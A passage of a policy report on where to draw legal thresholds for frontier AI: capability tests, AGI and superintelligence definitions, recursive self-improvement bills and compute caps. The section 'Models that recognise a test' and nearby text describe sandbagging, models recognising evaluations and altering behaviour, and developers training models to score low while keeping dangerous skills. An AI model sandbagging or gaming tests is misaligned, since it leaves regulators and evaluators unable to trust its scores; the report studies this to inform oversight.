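Test results will often be inconclusive, and somebody has to bear the burden of that uncertainty. When OpenAI first assessed GPT-6 Astra, it announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. If a law covers only models that testers have shown to be dangerous, the public bears the risk that a weak test missed a danger. If it covers every model that testers can't clear, developers have to prove that their models are safe, which will be hardest for small developers.

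### How Moonshot lowered Kimi's score

Moonshot removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its successor to Kimi K3, before releasing the model's weights. According to AsiaOne, it cut the material from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general coding skills. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with an open release. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

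| Model | Tasks solved | At an 80% pass mark | At an 85% pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | not covered | not covered |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% | covered | not covered |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | covered | covered |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% | covered | covered |

This is a strong argument for capability thresholds. Removing the material makes the model less useful to attackers, and a pass mark of 85% would reward Moonshot for doing it. A compute threshold gives developers no such incentive, because leaving out a little hacking material hardly changes the number of operations. Ordinary users also seem to lose little. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

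The cuts also had a limited effect. The hacking score rose by 57 points between Kimi K3 and the uncut version of its successor, and removing the material lowered it by only 9.5 points. Most of the gain probably came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further on hacking material, which might restore some of the lost skill using a small fraction of the original compute. A threshold for open-weight models should therefore use the score after a serious attempt at such retraining.

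Moonshot wrote the test, ran it and reported the results, including the one for its Chinese competitor DeepSeek. A law that used this test with a pass mark of 85% would exempt Moonshot's model and cover DeepSeek's. Nothing suggests that Moonshot designed the test with this in mind, but a law that let companies choose their own tests would give them a strong incentive to design or pick ones that exempt their own models.

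Developers can also lower a score without making a model safer, by training it to do badly on the test while it keeps the skill. A regulator can't use the score alone to distinguish this from what Moonshot did. To tell the difference, it would have to inspect the training data or try to restore the skill through further training, and both require the developer's cooperation if the model is closed.

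### The EU's Annex XIII

The European Union already has a partial capability threshold. Besides presuming systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, it lets the Commission designate other models using the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act. These cover:

- the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the compute used for training;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
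- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomously the model works, how well it learns new tasks and what tools it can use;
- the number of business and individual users.

Only the third item measures ability directly. Annex XIII names no test, sets no pass mark and gives the criteria no weights. It is hardly a threshold under the definition in this report's first section, except that it presumes a model has wide reach once it has 10,000 business users. The Commission can choose suitable evidence for each model. Because the annex mentions biological sequences, the Commission also has reason to look at specialised models that take little compute.

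The disadvantage is that developers can't work out for themselves whether they are covered. A start-up with a good biology model may have to wait for a decision and then argue over which benchmarks matter with officials who can choose among all the criteria. Companies with their own evaluation teams will do better in that argument. The Commission could reduce the uncertainty by publishing the tests it intends to use, but it has made further work on the criteria a low priority.

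### Lines that companies draw for themselves

AI developers set most of the capability thresholds in use today. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed safety commitments. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, describes the general approach as "if-then commitments", in which a company takes certain steps, such as tighter security or a pause, if a model reaches a certain ability. It argues that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role these commitments give them. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they write, which gives the developers' own thresholds legal force.

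A company that sets its own capability thresholds can also change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons, both changed since its previous risk report. A company may have good reasons for such changes, because its first definitions were guesses about models that did not yet exist. But it makes the changes just as its newest models approach the old thresholds, and it profits from releasing those models.

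METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's claims several times in 2026. In the spring, METR (2026) examined a report which concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the report's evidence did not support it. The report relied on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

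In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) considered a different claim, that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm by acting against human intentions. The reviewers' best guess was again that the company was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. If the risk is low mainly because the models have limited ability, that reason will no longer hold once they become capable enough.

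In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research, although the risk at the time was low. METR had seen a great deal of internal data but could publish little of it. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but the redactions leave the public unable to check whether Anthropic's models have crossed the threshold that matters most to competitors.

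These reviews are better than no outside check, and Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing them. But the October review relied solely on the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a more basic problem is the lack of settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, which leaves auditors without a clear standard. This objection is weaker for hacking, where a test can at least show that a model broke into a network.

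### Government tests

AISI tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI released it. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) stresses in its abstract that the safeguards were off, so the results do not reflect public use. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Even so, the test is good evidence of dangerous ability, because it had no planted way in and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating. No British law attaches duties to such a result, so the consequences depended on OpenAI.

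Developers who give governments early access to their models learn about weaknesses before release, can cite an official test in their favour, and have staff who get to know the people who may later write the rules. A developer outside the arrangement may first learn of its own test result when the government publishes it.

Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3 shows the difference. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, published their assessment on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release and a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Their overall estimate of its hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone, while other models' estimates used more tasks in more areas. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 at 24%.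 It did not gain full control of a target in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average.

There are several objections to using such evaluations as legal thresholds. There were few tests, and all 41 ExploitBench tasks involve one piece of software. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison shows which model is more capable, not which one a criminal could more easily use. UK AISI and CAISI acknowledge both limits, and they also report that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

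The remaining objection concerns the American government's motives, since it competes with China in AI. In the same month, the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. An earlier CAISI evaluation, which included Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, reported a "CCP alignment score" (for the Chinese Communist Party) alongside results on hacking, science and mathematics. Governments may have good reasons to study political bias in models, but reporting it alongside technical scores makes those scores look political too.

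A biased tester might score Chinese models too low or too high. A low score makes them look inferior to American models, but under a capability threshold it would exempt them from regulation. A government that wants to promote its own industry may therefore prefer low scores for foreign models in public comparisons and high ones when the scores determine legal duties. For this reason, a test that decides legal duties should come from an agency with no role in promoting the national industry, and foreign developers should be able to see the method and challenge the result. The joint test with Britain was a modest step in this direction. Ziosi concludes that California needs a stronger system of evaluation, because its law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims.

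### Models that recognise a test

A capability threshold assumes that a model behaves in a test much as it would elsewhere. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't show that the model hid any abilities, because alignment evaluations check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, not how well it can hack, and a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behaviour. But testers can no longer assume that a model takes their scenarios for real.

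Anthropic researchers used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scored how much awareness of being tested had shaped the model's behavior. The judge found that this awareness affected a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company hardly estimates whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a regulator doesn't know how to correct the model's test score.

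The danger with a capability test is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. Anthropic judges it unlikely that its models have strong hidden capabilities, but lists the possibility among the limitations of its risk report. A developer could benefit from sandbagging it never asked for, because a low score would exempt it from the duties that apply above the threshold. Testers can partly guard against this by rewarding the model for good performance during further training, and by investigating any model that is much worse at hacking than its coding ability would suggest. Both checks take time and require deep access to the model.

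### A general index as a legal trigger

Some of these problems would shrink if the law used an average over many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one number, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. It relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a student's ability and each question's difficulty together. In its common form,

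probability of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's ability, D the task's difficulty and a how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty solves it half the time. With a = 0.1, a model 10 points better solves it 73% of the time.

With this method, a regulator can compare models that took different tests, and can replace tests that have leaked or become too easy without starting a new scale. A developer would also find it harder to manipulate 40 results than one. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic has used a version that combines public benchmarks with Anthropic's own in evaluations under its safety framework.

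A general index measures danger only indirectly, though, so using it to trigger legal duties loses the main benefit of testing abilities. Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro cut its hacking score by 9.5 points but left its coding strong, so a general index would barely have moved, and Moonshot would have gained no legal benefit from the removal. A specialised biology tool might not register on the index at all, because it can't take most of the tests.

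Somebody also has to control the index's scale. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, run at its medium setting, at 150, and described keeping those values as a "rough plan". It also planned to let users choose their own set of benchmarks, which would change the results. If a law set its trigger at 150 and a later revision of the benchmarks raised most scores by three points, models that had scored between 147 and 150 could become covered without having changed. Similarly, New York's dairy farms become covered when the state counts methane over 20 years instead of 100. A legislature would have to freeze one version of the index and schedule its revision, as climate negotiators did with methane's value of 28.

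An index is more useful for ranking models. The AI Act's criterion is whether a model matches the most advanced ones, and an index gives the Commission and the developer a common starting point for arguing about that. It can also help identify models that are surprisingly capable for their declared compute.

### Compute as the filter for testing

Heim and Koessler answer most objections to compute thresholds by saying that compute should only select which models get a closer look. Capability tests are one way to take that closer look. In the first section's invented example, ten of 100 models are dangerous. Suppose regulators test all 40 models above the low compute threshold, and the test wrongly flags one in ten harmless models.

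| Rule | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|
| High compute threshold alone | 5 | 3 |
| Low compute threshold alone | 9 | 31 |
| Low threshold, then a test that catches 80% of dangerous models | about 7 | about 3 |
| Low threshold, then a test that catches 50% | 4 or 5 | about 3 |

With a good test, the combination covers about two more dangerous models than the high threshold does, without burdening harmless ones more. The advantage disappears if the test catches fewer than about 56% of the dangerous models that reach it, which is why sandbagging and small test budgets matter so much. The combination also always misses the tenth dangerous model, which stays below the filter.

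Capability tests need not be expensive to run once somebody has built them. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, 12 runs of Zero Energy cost about $2,000, and the computing to test 40 such models would cost about $81,000. Staff and security would add much more, but a government could cover those costs. This weakens the argument that start-ups need a high compute threshold because they can't afford tests.

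The filter therefore has to be low. A filter at 10^26 FLOP would exempt most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 from testing. At 10^25, more start-ups would have to be tested, but the burden would be light if the government paid. Specialised biology models need a separate filter, such as the 10^23 threshold in Biden's executive order.

Compute should do more than select models for testing. Security duties during training still have to depend on planned compute, because a test comes too late to trigger them. The more expensive duties can then depend on the test, provided that the developer doesn't write it, choose its budget or control what the testers may publish.

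## Using a definition of AGI or superintelligence as the threshold

A capability test produces a score, even if people disagree about what the score means. Some contracts and bills instead define a term such as "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence". When money or legal duties depend on that definition, whoever interprets it decides who has crossed the threshold. The best-documented case is a commercial contract between OpenAI and Microsoft.

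### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and obtained rights to use its technology. Those rights covered only what OpenAI built before it reached AGI, and the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent would decide when that had happened. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's directors could therefore, in principle, vote to cut their largest investor off from new models. Even without a vote, that possibility gave OpenAI leverage in later negotiations.

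The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on a narrower test in 2023. Under that test, OpenAI would reach AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profit owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This suited Microsoft, because OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year and looked far from passing. The test also had little to do with intelligence, since a company could earn $100 billion from an ordinary product with enough customers, while a laboratory that gave away a system as able as any person would never pass.

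In October 2025, as part of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, the companies changed the clause again. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Microsoft's rights to the models and products would last until 2032 whether or not AGI arrived. If OpenAI earned $50 billion a year and paid Microsoft a fifth of it, a one-year delay in verification would be worth $10 billion to Microsoft.

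The panel could only check a declaration of AGI that had already been made, so it protected Microsoft against an early announcement but not a late one. This was sensible when OpenAI was the party with a reason to announce early.

Six months later the companies dropped the idea. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced in April, it will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but the total is now capped. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032 but loses exclusivity, and it no longer shares its own revenue with OpenAI. OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud company. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* lists the removal of the "controversial AGI clause" among the main changes. Prior's (2026) *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* reports that Microsoft booked that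 amount from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI, including the revenue share, in the year to June 2026.

| Version | What counted as AGI | Who decided | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's charter definition | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, which could end Microsoft's access |
| 2023, as reported | Systems able to earn about $100 billion for early investors | OpenAI's board, bound by the profit test | Microsoft, because the test was distant |
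| October 2025 | Whatever the panel accepted | OpenAI declared, the panel verified | Microsoft on models, OpenAI on revenue if the panel agreed |
| April 2026 | Nothing | Nobody | Microsoft got certain payments, OpenAI a cap and a free choice of cloud |

In February 2024 Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had become a competitor, sued the company in California and asked the court to find that GPT-4 was already AGI and so outside Microsoft's licence. His complaint quoted Microsoft's own researchers, who had written in 2023 that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early and incomplete version of AGI. Musk withdrew the suit that June, before the judge had ruled on the question.

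### What the competing definitions measure

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by how well a system does work that people pay for. To apply this definition, a judge would have to decide which jobs make up most of the economy's valuable work and whether the system does them better than the people who do them now. A developer that sells agents to businesses produces evidence of this, while one that keeps an equally good system for its own research produces very little. The definition would therefore probably apply first to the developer that sells the most.

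Google DeepMind researchers proposed a grid in *Levels of AGI* (2023). As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains, it separates how well a system performs (depth) from how many kinds of task it can do (breadth). A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one beats 90% of skilled adults, and the scale goes up to systems that beat everyone. To count as Competent AGI, a system has to reach that level on most cognitive tasks and can be poor at the rest. The researchers put 2023 chatbots one level lower, at "Emerging".

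Shane Legg, who co-wrote the paper and co-founded DeepMind, also uses the term "Minimal AGI" for an agent that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, sets a much higher threshold, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities, including the scientific creativity of the best minds. He has suggested testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity. Google could therefore honestly announce AGI by Legg's definition or deny it by Hassabis's.

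Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to replace such arguments with a measurement. They count a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of "a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human intelligence behind most modern IQ tests, and adapt the tests that psychologists give people. Ten broad abilities, such as mathematics, vision, reasoning and memory, each contribute up to 10% of the score, and a system that reaches 100% is AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 earned nothing for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and remember what it learns.

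| Definition | Comparison | Breadth needed | Developer it would probably cover first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | People doing paid work | Most valuable work | The largest seller of AI agents |
| Levels of AGI, Competent | Median skilled adult | Most cognitive tasks | The leading general-purpose laboratory |
| Legg's Minimal AGI | A typical person | What people can usually do | The leading general-purpose laboratory, somewhat sooner |
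| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | All ten abilities | The first laboratory to fix its weakest ability |
| Hassabis | The best human minds | The full range | Perhaps nobody for years |

If duties depend on a definition of AGI or superintelligence, the strictest definitions help the strongest developers, who can keep building more powerful systems without being covered. These definitions could also cover a company working on memory before one whose models are better at hacking.

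*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) scores families of AGI definitions against fixed criteria. The psychometric approach does well on two of them because it draws on a century of experience in building tests and specifies exactly whom the machine is compared with. But it doesn't specify whether performance on request is enough. It is therefore unclear whether a model that answers any exam question but never starts a task by itself would qualify, and a legislator who adopted the definition would have to settle this in the text of the law.

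### GPT-6.2 Astra under two definitions

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run of the Zero Energy hacking test, and it also writes software and solves difficult mathematical problems. Under *Levels of AGI*, it could count as a Competent AGI if it also matched the median skilled adult on most other cognitive tasks, even if its memory were poor.

Under *A Definition of AGI*, GPT-6.2 Astra could score at most 90% if it still got zero for long-term memory storage, as GPT-5 did. It would then not be AGI, no matter how many networks it broke into. A law that banned unlicensed AGI could therefore allow the model's release under this definition and block it under the other.

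The method of averaging matters too. Hendrycks and colleagues add the ten scores together, so a very good result in one ability can make up for a bad one elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that human intelligence does not work like this, because an extreme deficiency in one ability usually impairs the whole person. It varies the averaging rule with an exponent p:

AGI score = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + x₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p),

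where each x is the score for one ability as a fraction of full marks. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. Smaller values of p give more weight to the weakest abilities. A model with full marks in nine abilities and zero in the tenth scores 90% at p = 1 and 81% at p = 0.5. As p approaches zero, its score falls to nothing.

If a statute set the threshold at 85%, the choice of the exponent p would decide whether it covered this model. Few legislators would notice that choice in a technical annex, although it has the same kind of effect as choosing a 20-year or 100-year time horizon for methane. The coherence-based rule probably describes general intelligence better, but it is a worse rule for a regulator who fears hacking or weapons design, since a model that lacks one ability can still be very dangerous.

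### Bills and petitions against superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means something well beyond AGI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing it. The statement describes systems that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that development can be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

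The petition names no body to determine whether scientists agree or the public is convinced, though a petition can leave such details to others. A ban on developing something nobody has built also needs an earlier threshold, because inspectors have to know which training run to stop before it produces the banned system.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned the idea into a federal bill, which they unveiled in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). The summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers two kinds of system:

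- one that shows, or that somebody could easily modify to show, abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks";
- one with enough ability to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

The first part sets a much lower bar than the October 2025 statement. In one respect it is also lower than most definitions of AGI, because a system only has to match human performance over a "broad range" of tasks instead of nearly all of them. The summary doesn't specify which humans. GPT-6.2 Astra would have a fair chance of counting as superintelligence under this bill while falling short of AGI under *A Definition of AGI*. If an official used average people as the comparison, the same could be true of several other models already on sale, so the ban might apply to current products even though it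 sounds as if it concerns future machines.

The words "easily be modified" would affect open-weight developers most, because anyone can retrain their models. A small company that published a fairly good model could face the question of whether it meets the definition before a large company with a better model does.

The bill would create a cabinet-level agency, advised by a board of experts, to enforce the ban. It would also pause advanced AI development until the agency had rules in place, so the definition would matter less at first, when the pause would stop the leading laboratories anyway. Companies that evaded the prohibition would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. These penalties would give developers a strong reason to deny that a system met the definition.

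Representative Ro Khanna planned a narrower bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A series of steps is easier to work with than a single threshold because a mistake about one step does less harm. But the laboratories would negotiate the steps among themselves, and those with the most advanced models would know best where a step would hurt their rivals.

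### Recursive self-improvement in California's bills

In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design even better machines and so leave human intelligence far behind. This process is now called recursive self-improvement, and in December 2026 two proposed California bills, AB 1 and SB 27, made it a legal category. Mowshowitz reports that AB 1 would treat it as a catastrophic risk and that SB 27 would cap the share of computing power that leading laboratories use for it.

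People use "recursive self-improvement" for different activities. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) describes models "teaching themselves autonomously". Focal News describes AI systems that build more capable successors. Data Governance Signal describes SB 27's cap as applying to the compute used to build more capable systems, which would include training that people plan and direct. Suppose a laboratory spends 45% of its compute on serving customers, 10% on safety and 45% on research into better models, and AI agents plan and run a third of that research. The table applies a hypothetical 30% cap to this laboratory.

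| What the cap applies to | Share of the laboratory's compute | Effect of a 30% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Building more capable systems by any method | 45% | Must cut this research by a third |
| Research that AI agents plan and run | 15% | Could double it |
| Models improving themselves with no human involvement | 0% | None |

The final wording of the definition will therefore matter as much as the percentage, which is likely to get more attention. Under a narrow definition, laboratories could also put an engineer in nominal charge of each experiment, which would move it from the middle row to the first, where the cap would not apply.

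SB 27 would also make laboratories wait before they use a new model internally to train others. Someone would have to decide whether an engineer who asks the model to fix a bug in the training code is using it that way. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a piece for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson treats distinguishing routine AI development from true self-improvement as a central problem, and also asks which configurations of people and AI systems call for stronger safeguards. Basing a statute on those configurations seems more promising, because an inspector can more easily see whether a person approves each experiment than whether a process is truly recursive.

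Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold would depend on how the definition is worded. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the company put Claude's share of its merged code at 80%. METR later estimated that the company's benchmark scores had improved in a year by as much as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help, with substantial uncertainty. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the usual rate. Anthropic had therefore met a definition based on AI writing most of the code by May, but would fall just short of one that required AI alone to double the pace. It would be well short of one that required models to improve themselves without human direction, because its staff still decide what to train and when.

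Salvaggio thinks the word "self" is part of the problem because it suggests a machine acting alone, when the improvement takes place inside a company. This is a good reason for legislators to define the company's activity, since a company has records and can be fined.

The two bills divide the decision among several parties. Under SB 27, a laboratory would sort its own compute into categories in its monthly reports, and independent evaluators would check the classifications. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services could also limit the deployment of models (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). Before setting a limit, the office would have to make findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal. AB 1 would require developers to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally. State-assigned evaluators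 would provide independent oversight at developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). State assignment is an improvement on letting companies choose their own evaluators, which was the main complaint about the evaluators in Anthropic's draft bill.

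### Announcing and denying arrival

Critics of vague thresholds worry that the strongest developers will decide when they have crossed them. These developers hold nearly all the evidence about their unreleased systems and can choose among respectable definitions. Whether they benefit from declaring AGI depends on the consequences. OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early when reaching it would have ended its payments to Microsoft. That reason disappeared in April 2026, and bills such as the one from Sanders and Casar would give OpenAI a strong reason to declare AGI late or never.

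Investors give companies the opposite incentive. Salvaggio connects talk of an intelligence explosion with the AI boom, and notes that soon after METR's estimate came out, Anthropic was about to go public at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company can benefit from persuading investors that its systems are beginning to improve themselves while assuring regulators that those systems don't meet the legal definition. Both statements could be accurate if the definitions differ. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic or METR distorted the estimate, but Anthropic's redactions to METR's report keep outsiders from checking either statement properly.

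Smaller developers have fewer choices. A start-up can't plausibly announce AGI to impress investors, and it can't afford a long dispute with an agency that decides its model is superintelligent. If the line is unclear, officials can also apply it first to foreign companies their government distrusts, and a Chinese laboratory would find it hard to tell whether a judgement was technical or political. Whoever enforces the law has the power to interpret a vague term, as do the largest firms, which is partly why some of those firms dislike vague laws too.

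### Courts and expert bodies

Defenders of broad definitions answer that law is full of vague terms that work. The Sherman Act, the American competition law of 1890, prohibits contracts "in restraint of trade". Read literally, this covers almost any contract, since a company that agrees to sell goods to one buyer can't sell the same goods to another. In 1911 the Supreme Court limited the prohibition to unreasonable restraints, and later judges worked out what that meant. Patent law denies protection to an invention that would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. That person is hypothetical, like the well-educated adult in *A Definition of AGI*, but patent offices and courts apply the standard routinely. Medicines regulators likewise rely on expert committees to judge whether a drug is safe and effective.

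Unlike a compute threshold, a broad term also doesn't go out of date when algorithms improve. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers a very different range of abilities in 2026 than it did in 2023, while "matches a well-educated adult" still means roughly the same thing.

This is a good reply, but patent and competition law developed under conditions that a definition of AGI would lack. Courts decided thousands of disputes, lawyers learned from the results, and a wrong decision about one patent did limited damage. Very few developers will ever come near a definition of AGI, and a correct ruling that takes four years may concern a model the company has already replaced. The reply is stronger for a rule that officials apply often. California's emergency office would review SB 27's caps every quarter, so within a few years developers and evaluators could build up precedent on what counts as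 self-improvement.

American courts also limit vagueness by refusing to enforce criminal laws that ordinary people can't understand. A 20-year sentence for developing something with abilities over a "broad range" of tasks would invite a challenge on those grounds. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Congress could still expressly authorize an AI agency to define superintelligence in detail, and would be wise to do so if it wanted the agency's experts, rather than the courts, to decide what the term means.

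OpenAI and Microsoft had an expert panel in their contract, and within six months they gave it up in exchange for fixed dates and a cap on payments. Their reasons may have been purely commercial, but they had excellent lawyers and a strong incentive to make the definition work if it was worth having. A legislature can't rely on fixed dates, because nobody knows when a system will become dangerous. It can avoid the panel's main defect by letting the agency open the question itself, without waiting for a developer's declaration. The statute would also have to specify the group of people used for comparison, the range of tasks and whether performance on request is enough, since each of these can change whether a model meets the definition.

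## Drawing one line for several countries

A threshold in a national law divides costs among companies, and one shared by several countries also divides costs among countries. The rate for converting methane into carbon dioxide equivalents has the same effect in climate agreements. American and Chinese companies train nearly all of the most powerful models. Most other governments have no company close to any proposed threshold, but their access to chips and AI services would depend on where negotiators set it.

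### The American diffusion rule

The United States tried to draw such a line by itself in January 2025. In its last days, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which controlled exports of advanced AI chips and of the weights of the most powerful closed models. Developers needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model to much of the world if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in Biden's executive order. Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. The line would therefore rise automatically if a developer anywhere released a stronger open-weight model.

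The limits on chips mattered more to most governments, and they depended on a country's tier.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The US and 18 partners, such as Japan, Britain, Germany and Taiwan | Few limits |
| Second | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia and the UAE | About 50,000 chips per country through 2027, with more for approved companies |
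| Third | China, Russia and others under US arms embargoes | Practically none |

A second-tier country that used all 50,000 chips for one training run, at 40% of their peak speed, would need 58 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. Its universities and other companies could not use the chips during that time.

Nvidia objected that the rule would weaken American competitiveness without making anyone safer. Microsoft asked the new Trump administration to remove the limits on the second tier, arguing that customers there would otherwise turn to Chinese suppliers. Both companies wanted to sell to those countries, but the prediction was plausible. The European Commission complained that 17 of the EU's 27 members were outside the first tier. Poland, a NATO ally, was in the same tier as Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which Just Security described as stuck in the middle of US-Chinese competition. The tiers reflected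 a country's closeness to Washington more than the danger of its AI models.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. It argued that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025) recommended keeping some form of country tiers, with better treatment for India, Israel and Poland and more effort against smuggling to China. It also recommended that the government use chips as leverage, which would make the line a subject of constant bargaining for countries in the middle.

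### A cap on every training run

A treaty could instead set the same limit for everyone. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, has since published a much more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The table adds the approximate cost of the computing, at $3 million per 10^25 FLOP.

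| Training run | Rule in the draft | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Up to $3,000 |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, on site | $3,000 to $300,000 |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine | Above $300,000 |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | Above $30,000 |

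Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full speed need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24, so a small hidden group of chips could not break the ban quickly.

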